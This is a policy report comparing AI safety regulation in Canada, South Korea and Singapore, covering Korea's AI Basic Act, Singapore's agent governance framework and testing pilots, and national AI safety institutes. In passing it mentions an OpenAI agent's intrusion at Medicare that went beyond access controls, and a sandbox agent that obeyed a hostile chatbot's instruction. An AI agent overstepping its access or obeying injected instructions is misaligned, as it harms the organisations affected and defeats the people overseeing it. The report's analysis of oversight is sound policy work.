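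Like AIDA, C-34 leaves many of its important terms to regulations, including which services it covers. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, calls the bill an important first step whose effect depends on those details. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) quotes an opposition member who told Parliament that, by the government's own estimates, the bill's regulator, the Commission, would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could make rules or issue guidance.

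C-34 has better prospects than AIDA had, because the government now has a majority. In early December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year (howardalaw, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). Debate there has focused on the age ban and the definition of hate speech more than on chatbots.

Solomon has mostly offered reassurance about frontier models. In September he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). The week Australia announced its six duties, he expressed concerns about frontier AI and called Canadians' safety the "number one priority" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*).

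### How far pressure went

Public pressure worked faster than legislation. OpenAI made its promises six days after the newspaper report, while the bill that followed the shooting had not passed by December. The threat of legislation probably helped, since ministers had hinted at new laws and OpenAI had reason to look cooperative before a bill was drafted. If the government had credibly ruled out new laws, OpenAI might have promised less.

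But the pressure began only after eight people had died and a journalist had found out about the account. It also worked only on OpenAI. Google and Anthropic, which also run chatbots, were not party to its promises. OpenAI's concessions were easy to make, and much of what it promised continued work already under way. British Columbia says OpenAI refused when the province asked for something that could hurt the company in court.

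The province may still obtain the Canadian killer's chat history through the California courts. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand.

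## How does South Korea's AI Basic Act reach foreign developers?

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that no other country had formal safety requirements for frontier systems, though the EU as a bloc already had some. The Act also applies to anything a company does abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. OpenAI has therefore formally had duties under the Act since January, but by August it still had not registered the local representative that the Act requires of large foreign companies.

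The Act both promotes and regulates AI. Seventeen articles cover developing AI technology and industry, and six cover what AI companies must do, according to the official contents list (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). An enforcement decree sets the thresholds, and the government can change it without a new Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT both promotes the industry and enforces the companies' duties.

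### Duties that depend on the product or its use

The act imposes three kinds of duty, covering transparency, "high-impact" uses and the safety of frontier models, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The transparency rules require a company that offers generative AI to tell users beforehand that they will be using it, and to label what the AI produces. They apply both to OpenAI and to a start-up in Busan that builds a picture app on OpenAI's model.

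The duties for high-impact AI depend on what a system is used for. A company first checks whether the use falls in one of the fields the law lists, such as lending or hiring, and then how serious the risk is. If the use qualifies, the company needs a risk management plan, human oversight, safeguards for users, records, and a way to explain the system's results. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry for a ruling. South Korea has combined a list of uses with a general test of risk, two approaches that Australian officials had to choose between.

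Doubt remains about which AI uses and which companies the Act covers. At a seminar in November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, asked whether the lending category also covers insurance premiums and automated investing (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang also described a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The duties apply to companies that "provide" AI, and the bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally. It would then not have to tell applicants about the AI, so a rejected applicant might never learn that there was something to challenge. Kang did not say this reading was correct, but said the law should rule it out.

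### Which models cross the compute threshold

The safety duties in Article 32 matter most for frontier developers. They require a company to identify, assess and reduce a model's risks throughout its life, set up a system to monitor and handle safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry.

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, gives the threshold as 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly describes the figure as operations per second, a speed no computer comes close to.

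The rule of six operations per parameter per token shows roughly where the line falls. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only these "active" parameters go into the sum. For a model with one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is above the threshold. With 300 billion active parameters and the same data:

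6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The smaller model is below the Korean threshold but well above the EU's. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 833 billion active parameters to reach the Korean threshold. The smaller model would reach it if it were trained on about 56 trillion tokens.

Compute is only the first of three conditions that a model must meet, according to BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a software industry group's comment on the ministry's draft notice about how to comply. The model must also use state-of-the-art technology and risk a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. These two conditions are much harder to measure than compute, so a developer whose model is over the compute threshold could still argue that rivals have overtaken the model or that its risks are not broad enough.

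This makes it hard to say which models qualify. Probably none is Korean, since Schwab and colleagues found no middle-power developer above the compute threshold. The leading American developers don't publish enough to confirm whether their models qualify. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish the frameworks that California requires of developers above the same threshold, so their largest models very likely meet the first condition. The newest of these probably meet the second as well. The third condition is a matter of judgement, and a company's lawyers would contest that one.

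The draft notice would also change how computing is calculated for the threshold. It would count all training-related computing, including data preparation and later fine-tuning, but let a company exclude whatever did not materially improve the model's performance. BSA points out that the notice does not define "materially". A developer slightly above the threshold would have a reason to claim that some of its computing did not materially improve the model.

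BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also objects that if a foreign developer trains a model just short of the threshold and a Korean firm pushes it over by fine-tuning, the Korean firm would take on all the Article 32 duties and the original developer would have none. The Korean firm's duties would cover even risks from the original training that it cannot see. That would be unfair, but it should be rare. If the original model used 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Korean firm would have to add 5 × 10²⁴, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes and would cost millions of dollars.

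### Reporting an incident within a day

The draft notice would require developers to tell the ministry about a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. They would have seven days from that first report to describe their immediate response, and fifteen days to explain the cause, the damage and how they will prevent a repeat. California normally allows fifteen days for the first report.

BSA wants more time to report incidents and a narrower definition of them. The draft's definition includes any case where a risk to life, safety or basic rights materialises. The Korean constitution's basic rights include privacy, reputation and property, so a chatbot's false statement about someone might qualify. BSA warns that companies would over-report, or would assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. The draft also doesn't specify clearly whether the 24 hours start when a company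 suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred or has confirmed it.

Some of BSA's complaint about the drafting is fair. But its proposal to limit reports to death, serious injury and major property damage would exclude an intrusion like the one at Medicare. Even the Korean draft might not cover a similar intrusion in Seoul. If the agent took no personal information, the ministry would have to show that the agent had infringed some other right or seriously harmed public safety. An experimental model also might not meet the three conditions.

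None of these deadlines binds anyone yet. The ministry published the draft in July and had not adopted it by late October.

### A representative in Korea

A government that wants safety documents from a company in California needs someone to ask. Korean privacy and telecommunications law already made some foreign companies appoint a domestic representative, and Article 36 of the AI Basic Act copies the idea. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, sets out the rule. It covers AI companies with no address or business office in Korea that meet any one of four tests:

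- revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year;
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order under the Act.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls this an exceptionally high bar that shields all but the largest technology companies. The first test is high, at about US$750 million, but 10 billion won is only about US$7.5 million at the same exchange rate, and a moderately successful start-up could earn that. The rule is more likely to miss a developer that gives its model weights away and sells very little.

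The representative can be a person or a company and need not be Korean, but must have an address in South Korea and be able to deal with officials in Korean. The representative submits the results of a frontier developer's safety measures, asks the ministry whether a use counts as high-impact, and helps the company carry out its high-impact duties, which includes checking that its documents are accurate and up to date. The role does not include handling complaints from users. If the representative breaks the law in doing this work, the Act treats the violation as the foreign company's own.

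The ministry expected the rule to cover the big American companies. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named two of them when the ministry outlined the decree in September 2025. Eleven months later, only Anthropic had appointed a representative and completed the registration, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (2026). Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork, while OpenAI had not finished the process.

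People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the companies were already talking to the ministry about the Act, so appointing a formal contact did not seem urgent. They said some may also have been waiting for the rules to change, because a bill from May would require foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint it as their contact.

There may be a legal reason too. Article 36 covers companies without a business office in Korea, and OpenAI and Google both have Korean subsidiaries. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea that the requirement depends on who actually runs the service, so a company whose foreign headquarters runs it may still need a representative. That purpose is sensible but isn't obvious from the wording, and a company that wanted to resist would probably challenge this interpretation first. The ministry planned to meet the foreign companies before the end of the year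 to find out what was delaying them.

South Korea's Fair Trade Commission has separately told large overseas platforms, including OpenAI and Google, to appoint representatives under consumer law by 21 January 2027, according to *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026). Companies that miss the deadline may be investigated immediately. These representatives handle consumer disputes and regulators' questions, so appointing one would not satisfy the AI Basic Act.

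### A fine of 30 million won

The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly US$22,000), which a developer with annual revenue of US$10 billion earns in about 70 seconds. The EU could fine the same developer more than 13,000 times as much. *매출 12배 껑충 뛸 때 손실 57조* (유, 2026), a report on Anthropic's stock market filing, puts the company's spending commitments at 703 trillion won, about 23 million times the maximum Korean fine.

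The decree sets the fine for failing to appoint a representative at 20 million won, whether it is the first violation or the third. 이 warns companies that a first offence will therefore not be cheap. That may be true for a small firm, but a frontier developer might well spend more on a representative than on the fine.

The ministry can fine companies for not telling users about the AI, not appointing a representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that neglects the Article 32 safety duties can therefore be fined only if the ministry investigates, orders it to comply, and the developer ignores the order. The power to order a stop is stronger than anything in Australia's six duties, but a company that defied such an order would owe the same 30 million won.

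The ministry has promised not to impose fines under the Act for at least the first year, so the earliest would come in late January 2027. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, tells exporters that the grace period also covers investigations, with some exceptions.

Companies have reasons to comply besides avoiding fines. A public order from the ministry would embarrass a developer that sells to Korean banks and government offices, and Anthropic registered when it faced no fine. IAPP expects serious oversight of AI in Korea to come from outside the AI Basic Act.

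### What ten months produced

While penalties are suspended, the Act has led to guidance and proposals for change, but so far no enforcement cases. The ministry issued guidelines alongside the decree and opened a help desk for companies. According to a ZDNet Korea headline, weekly enquiries to the desk had fallen to a third of their earlier level by the end of March. Companies may have had their questions answered or seen little to worry about before 2027.

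In late March the ministry also set up a 50-person group to review the Act, with separate divisions for academics and lawyers, industry, and civil society. ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (2026) reports that a smaller team began drafting amendments in September. Where opinions are sharply divided, the team may write two versions of an article and leave the choice open. BSA expects the group to consider whether compute is still the right measure and whether the safety duties should apply to models or to the systems built on them. The ministry planned to make its changes in the last quarter of the year.

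Members of the National Assembly are already proposing amendments to the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. Two of them directly concern frontier safety. One would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety, regardless of their FLOP count. The other would make companies decide in advance what an AI agent may do, and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI in June, the company would at least have had to specify whether the Medicare agent could try to get past access controls. Other bills would relax the labelling rules for minor photo editing or extend the high-impact duties to software that assigns work to employees.

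The amendments passed so far deal instead with AI adoption and training data. One set took effect in January and July. According to a law firm's summary, Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), it promotes AI in the public sector and widens the groups who should get help using AI to include job-seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region. Another, in October, requires that training data from government projects go into a shared public collection, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026).

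In November the presidential council on AI strategy decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. It also decided on a separate law for defence and security, which the Act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Any new duty on frontier developers will therefore probably come as an amendment.

### Too heavy or too light

When the government published its draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would damage Korea's competitiveness, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). Both criticisms have some merit because they mostly concern different parts of the Act.

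*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, criticises the Act for definitions that cover ordinary tools, "blunt" obligations such as labelling and compute thresholds, and reporting requirements that check a company's process instead of its results. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, had similar concerns about the scope of the high-impact rules.

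Korean companies have made more specific requests. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries sent the ministry 19 of them, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). The federation wants the ministry to exempt AI that staff use internally, unless the use is high-impact. It also thinks the definition of generative AI is loose enough to include software that only calculates a score, and that drug companies cannot tell whether a program for predicting toxicity counts as high-impact.

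Although the federation represents businesses, one of its requests is for a stricter rule that would require developers to supply information about how their models work. A Korean firm that builds a high-impact service on someone else's model needs this information, but under the Act the developer only has to make an effort to supply it. The Brisbane hospital with its triage tool would have the same problem.

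The federation and BSA also disagree about the draft notice. BSA wants the ministry to hold it back until the review of the Act is finished, so that companies don't prepare for rules that may soon change. The federation wants the ministry to hurry, because companies can't prepare until they see the rules. The federation has the better argument on frontier safety, because the duty has been in force since January and developers still have no binding instructions for meeting it.

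Civil society groups complain that the Act's requirements apply too rarely. They thought the decree defined high-risk AI too narrowly, and IAPP says the law does not apply to the great majority of businesses, which use AI without building it. In September, twelve members of the National Assembly introduced a separate bill that would let people demand an explanation or a review of an AI decision, according to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (2026).

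The critics who find the Act too weak are right, for now, about frontier models. Article 32 probably covers no Korean company, so the burden on local firms comes from the labelling and high-impact duties. Local firms have more reason than foreign ones to take those duties seriously, because the ministry also hands out research money and contracts. Korean companies would have a real grievance if they obeyed the law while OpenAI could delay complying, but stronger enforcement would address it as well as weaker rules would.

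### Korea's own models

The government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national plan for 2026 to 2028, lists twelve areas of work towards this goal, including acquiring AI models and "regulatory innovation". The main programme for models is a competition to build an "independent AI foundation model", in which the government reviews the teams in rounds. In its editorial *보안특화 AI, 일정 재설계가 맞다* (2026), Electronic Times said the second review was due in August and criticised officials for scheduling it alongside two other large AI competitions.

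The American export controls on Anthropic's best models in June 2026 strengthened the case for the programme, because Korean users had no equivalent at home. Ha Jung-woo, who runs the presidential council's daily work, warned in August that such controls could return at any time and said Korea must keep building its own AI (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha also wanted to review whether the project can narrow the gap with frontier models.

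This ambition helps to explain the law's design. The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP excludes every model Korean companies have trained so far, whereas the EU's lower threshold would cover a model like the smaller one in the worked example. Small fines and a year's grace help a local industry that is trying to catch up, but they help American developers more, because those were the only companies likely to face the safety duties. Low penalties are therefore a poor way to favour Korean firms, if that was the intention.

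The budget shows the same priorities. For 2027 the ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1 (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). Some gap is to be expected because data centres cost much more than testing, but the safety money also has to pay for understanding what foreign models can do. The government has also eased privacy law to allow limited use of personal data in AI development (Simmons & Simmons, 2026, *AI View*). After the GPT-6 Astra launch set off calls for a slowdown, 정 (2026), in *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*, summed up the Korean answer as "safe acceleration".

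If the national programme succeeds, a Korean model will eventually pass 10²⁶ FLOP and the Article 32 duties will apply to it. The Ministry of Science and ICT would then have to judge the safety of a model it had funded.

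## Why has Singapore relied on testing and guidance?

Singapore has no counterpart to South Korea's Article 32. Since 2019 its government has published voluntary frameworks and testing tools for companies, and it has reserved legislation for specific harms, such as faked videos of election candidates. After the Medicare breach, ministers told Parliament they were reviewing the safeguards for AI agents. In early November 2026 they were still developing these safeguards with industry and other governments, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). They had announced no law for frontier developers at that point.

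*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), calls the government's approach "practical and balanced". The government wants companies to adopt AI quickly and offers them a tax break for doing so. For 2027 and 2028, a business can deduct four times its AI spending from its taxable income, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). At Singapore's 17% company tax rate, the full deduction saves S$34,000 a year, about two-thirds of the amount spent.

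### A toolkit and a framework for generative AI

The first framework came out in 2019 and dealt with "traditional AI", as the law firm Stephenson Harwood calls it in its briefing *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. In 2022, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital industry, released AI Verify, a free software toolkit.

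A bank could use AI Verify to check a program that approves loans. The bank runs AI Verify on its own computers, feeds in test cases, and learns, for example, how much more often the program wrongly refuses women than men. It also answers questions about its procedures and attaches evidence. AI Verify then produces a report without setting a pass mark, and the bank may show the report to customers or keep it private. The original toolkit could not test a chatbot's free-form answers, so IMDA later added Moonshot, a tool for applications built on language models.

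In May 2024 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, published a framework for generative AI. Its nine parts range from data quality to incident reporting and safety research. It addressed frontier developers more directly than AI Verify had, proposing that they disclose their data, test results and safety measures in a standard form, like a food label. It also said that governments would need to know more about models with national security implications and might set a risk threshold for extra oversight, though Singapore has not set one.

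### What the 2026 framework asks of firms that use agents

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the framework for agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after receiving comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

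IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought. It primarily advises them to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and to enforce that limit in software. If an agent should never delete records, the firm should block the deletion command, because the agent may not follow a written instruction. Nobody should give an agent more access than they have themselves. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person or department, so that the logs show whose agent took each action.

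One of the case studies is an agent that runs the monthly payroll at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. This is a risky use, since the agent handles personal data and a mistaken payment is hard to reverse. It works like this:

1. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential. It sets which employees' records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer.
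2. The agent works through the payroll without seeing any salary, identity number or bank account. Secure hardware holds these and does the sensitive calculations, and gives the agent only reference codes and the reasons for any flagged items.
3. The hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.
4. A tamper-proof log records each step, including the blocked ones.

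Terminal 3 sets the ceiling at base salaries plus a margin, which limits how much the company can lose in a month. If salaries came to S$400,000 and the margin was 5%, the ceiling would be S$420,000. The hardware would stop a transfer of S$600,000, whether the agent had miscalculated or an attacker had tricked it. But it would allow one of S$415,000 that included a false expense claim, provided the claim was within the rules.

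IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that a person should approve. At Terminal 3, the director approves the terms in advance, and the case study mentions no second approval before payment. That may be enough, as IMDA elsewhere describes arrangements where a person approves only payments above a set amount. However, MDDI (2026) told Parliament in May that firms should not let irreversible actions happen "without human review", and firms may be unsure whether approving the terms in advance counts.

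Approval is also of little use if the reviewer no longer checks proposals carefully. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how fast they answer. A manager who approves 500 payments in a row at two seconds each is probably not reading them. If no reviewer is available, the system should block the action.

Within a firm, IMDA makes leaders responsible for deciding what agents may do, product teams for building and testing them, security staff for protecting them, and employees for using them properly. When an agent comes from a vendor, the contract should set out who is responsible for what, and the deployer should ask for logs and disclosures. If the vendor refuses, IMDA suggests restricting the agent's access to sensitive data or building an alternative in-house. Restricting access is good advice for a small customer because it doesn't require the vendor's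 consent.

IMDA also recommends sending an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access, and stopping the agent until a person has reviewed what happened. These measures might have helped in the Medicare case, but IMDA wrote its advice for deployers rather than for developers running experiments. IMDA thanks Google, Microsoft, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, among other companies, for their contributions, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

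### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, Britain and Taiwan. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to be live or intended for launch, and an outside firm had to test the whole application as well as the underlying model. The organisers thought that most earlier testing had dealt with the safety of models, which does not show whether a hospital's or bank's finished system is reliable.

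PwC tested a program that drafts emails to Standard Chartered's wealth management clients. PRISM Eval attacked Changi Airport's chatbot with thousands of hostile prompts, while Guardrails AI tested it by inventing typical users and generating questions they might ask. Softserve tested a Changi General Hospital program that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient.

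Testing at the hospital began by comparing the program's final output with a medical expert's. Softserve then added two checks: whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports, and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the standard medical guideline. With both checks, the hospital can tell whether a bad recommendation comes from misreading a report or misapplying the guideline. An overall score could hide such a mistake. If it gives every fact equal weight, a summary with the wrong number of polyps might still score well. The Brisbane hospital could test its triage tool similarly, without learning anything about the American company's training data.

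Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding suitable test data. Ready-made benchmarks helped with general risks such as offensive content, but not with questions about a firm's own documents. Most testers used another language model to grade the answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Most also needed people to check the automated grader.

The tests were also small. Most used a few hundred cases, which is too few to find rare failures. If an application fails once in 10,000 uses, the chance that 300 independent tests reveal the problem is:

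1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

With 10,000 tests, the chance rises to about 63%. In a guest article in the report, a founder of Guardrails AI says that roughly 10,000 prompts would catch such a failure with 99.99% confidence, but the correct number is about 92,000.

The pilot helped identify what testers lack, but it did not establish how safe the 17 applications were, because IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants ask for accredited testing firms and common standards, so that two firms testing the same system would reach the same result. IMDA has since written the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers five risks and advises firms on how much to test and what score is good enough.

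### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has approached the models themselves mainly through research. In April 2025, while many leading researchers were in Singapore for ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the government invited about 100 people to a separate meeting on AI safety. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

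The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that May. It divides the research into three areas. Risk assessment means measuring what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. Development means building systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Control means monitoring systems after release and being able to intervene when something goes wrong. The participants concentrated on work that rivals have reason to share. A company loses little by publishing a better test for dangerous abilities, since a competitor's accident could damage the whole industry.

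Researchers can agree on topics far more easily than governments can agree on rules. The document had no budget or deadlines, and the participants could not commit their employers to anything. Still, Singapore got people from competing American companies and Chinese institutions to work on one list, which would probably have been harder in Washington or Beijing. Its safety institute had already helped lead a joint test of a model with its American and British counterparts, which *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes.

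### Laws for particular harms

Singapore is quite willing to regulate technology companies. Several of its laws cover what people do with AI, though most do not mention it:

- The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets ministers order corrections to false statements, including those written by AI.
- Amendments to broadcasting law, in force since 2023, let IMDA order social media services to block content such as child sexual abuse material or incitement to terrorism.
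- The Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 lets the authorities order online services to act against scams and other crimes.
- An election law passed in October 2024 bans realistic fake images, audio and video of candidates during an election. A social media company that ignores an order to remove them faces a fine of up to S$1 million.
- The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, passed in November 2025, provides for a commission that can help victims of online abuse, including fake intimate images.

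Parliament can describe each of these harms precisely and name the company that must remove the content. Doing the same for loss of control would be much harder because experts still disagree about what to measure. None of the five laws regulates how a developer trains or tests a model.

Singapore also requires owners of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. This puts the duty on the victim, who may not know about the breach, as happened with Services Australia.

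### What Singapore gains from this approach

Guidance is quick to write and revise. IMDA updated its agent framework within four months. The assurance pilot began in February 2025 and its organisers released the findings on 29 May, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. South Korea's instructions for frontier developers, by contrast, were still in draft nine months after its Act took effect.

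Relying on testing and guidance also helps Singapore stay on good terms with both the United States and China. Google and Tencent both contributed case studies to the agent framework, and they risked little by doing so because neither was accepting a legal duty. A regulator with the power to investigate and fine companies would eventually have to use it on an American or Chinese one, and the other country would compare that with how its own companies were treated.

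The worry that a law would drive companies away is weaker. Google and OpenAI have regional offices in Singapore, which are easier to move than a headquarters. But both already have to comply with California's frontier law, so a similar law in Singapore would add fairly little to their costs.

### What guidance leaves to the developer

Singapore has no framework that can compel a frontier developer to disclose a test result or delay a release. In May 2026, opposition MP Louis Chua asked whether the government could assess how well Anthropic's Mythos model could find unknown software flaws, and whether it had access to the model (MDDI 2026). Under a law like the one Australia plans, officials might have been able to demand that access.

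On the same day, Sylvia Lim, another opposition member, asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary agent framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI named no trigger, but replied that it would monitor how each sector used agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

There is little evidence that any of this has changed what frontier developers do. The most relevant case is a sandbox in which Google and three Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a browser as a person would. One agent often included unnecessary personal details when filling in applications for social assistance. Another sometimes followed a hostile chatbot's instruction to visit a different website. IMDA suggests fixes for both problems but does not report that Google changed its model. The other case studies are about deployers. Dayos, a Singaporean software company, lets its agent handle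 60% of internal IT requests alone, requires an engineer's approval for another 30%, and does not let it handle the riskiest 10%. IMDA does not show that Dayos adopted these limits because of the framework.

The Medicare breach has made ministers somewhat less confident in guidance. The government still thinks its existing rules apply to agents but is looking at how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). The financial regulator has issued guidelines on AI risk and plans to ask firms in 2027 what more they need on agents. Teo is also studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*).

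Teo also told Parliament that no agency had received a report of an attack by an unsupervised AI agent. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Australian government could truthfully have said the same in August, two months after the Medicare breach.

Singapore's ministers are more open to binding rules at the international level. In September, foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the United Nations that countries need common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). The same month, Teo said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). If she meant this literally, it would be a large change from voluntary testing, because an airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until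 a regulator has certified it.

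## What can a small country's AI safety institute find out?

Australia, Canada, South Korea and Singapore each have an AI safety institute to test advanced models, but none can order a developer to hand over a model. The institutes work with whatever developers agree to show them, and with models that anyone can buy or download. They also learn from larger institutes, especially the UK's, which opened in 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute.

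The Australian, British and Canadian budgets in this table come from Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, which reported them from a Senate hearing in Canberra in June 2026.

| | Australia | Canada | South Korea | Singapore | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | Mid-2026 | November 2024 | November 2024 | May 2024 | November 2023 |
| Host | Industry department | Industry department | ETRI, a state electronics research institute | Nanyang Technological University | Science department |
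| Budget | A$29.9 million over four years | C$50 million over five years | The ministry's whole safety and trust budget for 2027 is under 30 billion won | S$50 million for the university centre that houses it | A$120 million a year |
| Power over developers | None | None | None of its own, though the AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis | None | None |
| Partners include | Anthropic; UK and Canadian institutes | Australian institute | International network | International network; US and UK institutes | Anthropic; Google DeepMind; Australian institute |
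| Published work includes | A commissioned report on AI agents | Joint tests | Joint tests | Joint tests, some of which it led | Its own tests of frontier models |

The Australian institute's budget averages about A$7.5 million a year, a sixteenth of the British institute's. Britain also spends more per resident, roughly A$1.70 a year compared with about 27 cents in Australia. Canada's budget of C$10 million a year is much closer to Australia's. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, proposes up to A$100 million a year, which would bring Australia's spending near the UK's total.

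### Australia's late start

In May 2024 Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, which committed its signatories to advancing the science of AI safety. The declaration supported creating safety institutes but set no deadline. Canada, South Korea and Singapore all had one by the end of 2024. Australia announced its own on 25 November 2025. The country's academy of technology and engineering, ATSE, published a statement the same day, *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025).

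The institute was to be operational by early 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*. In late May the government still described it as "currently being established", but by July it was open. Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney as assistant minister for technology, that the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations.

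Its first general manager is Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk policy for the Queensland government. She remains head of responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*. At the June hearing, Senator David Pocock asked why the government had not announced her appointment publicly. Paul Salmon joined as research lead in July, and Charlton said that others on the team had worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind. Their experience is useful because a new institute can otherwise spend its first year learning how to run tests.

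The government has described the institute's job less ambitiously over time. When Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Charlton announced it in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they promised it the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". In the National AI Plan a week or so later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected it to give independent advice to the regulators who ensure compliance. By June, Ayres was telling senators that it would advise but not regulate. A journalist's newsletter, *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, describes it as a body inside government with "no real powers".

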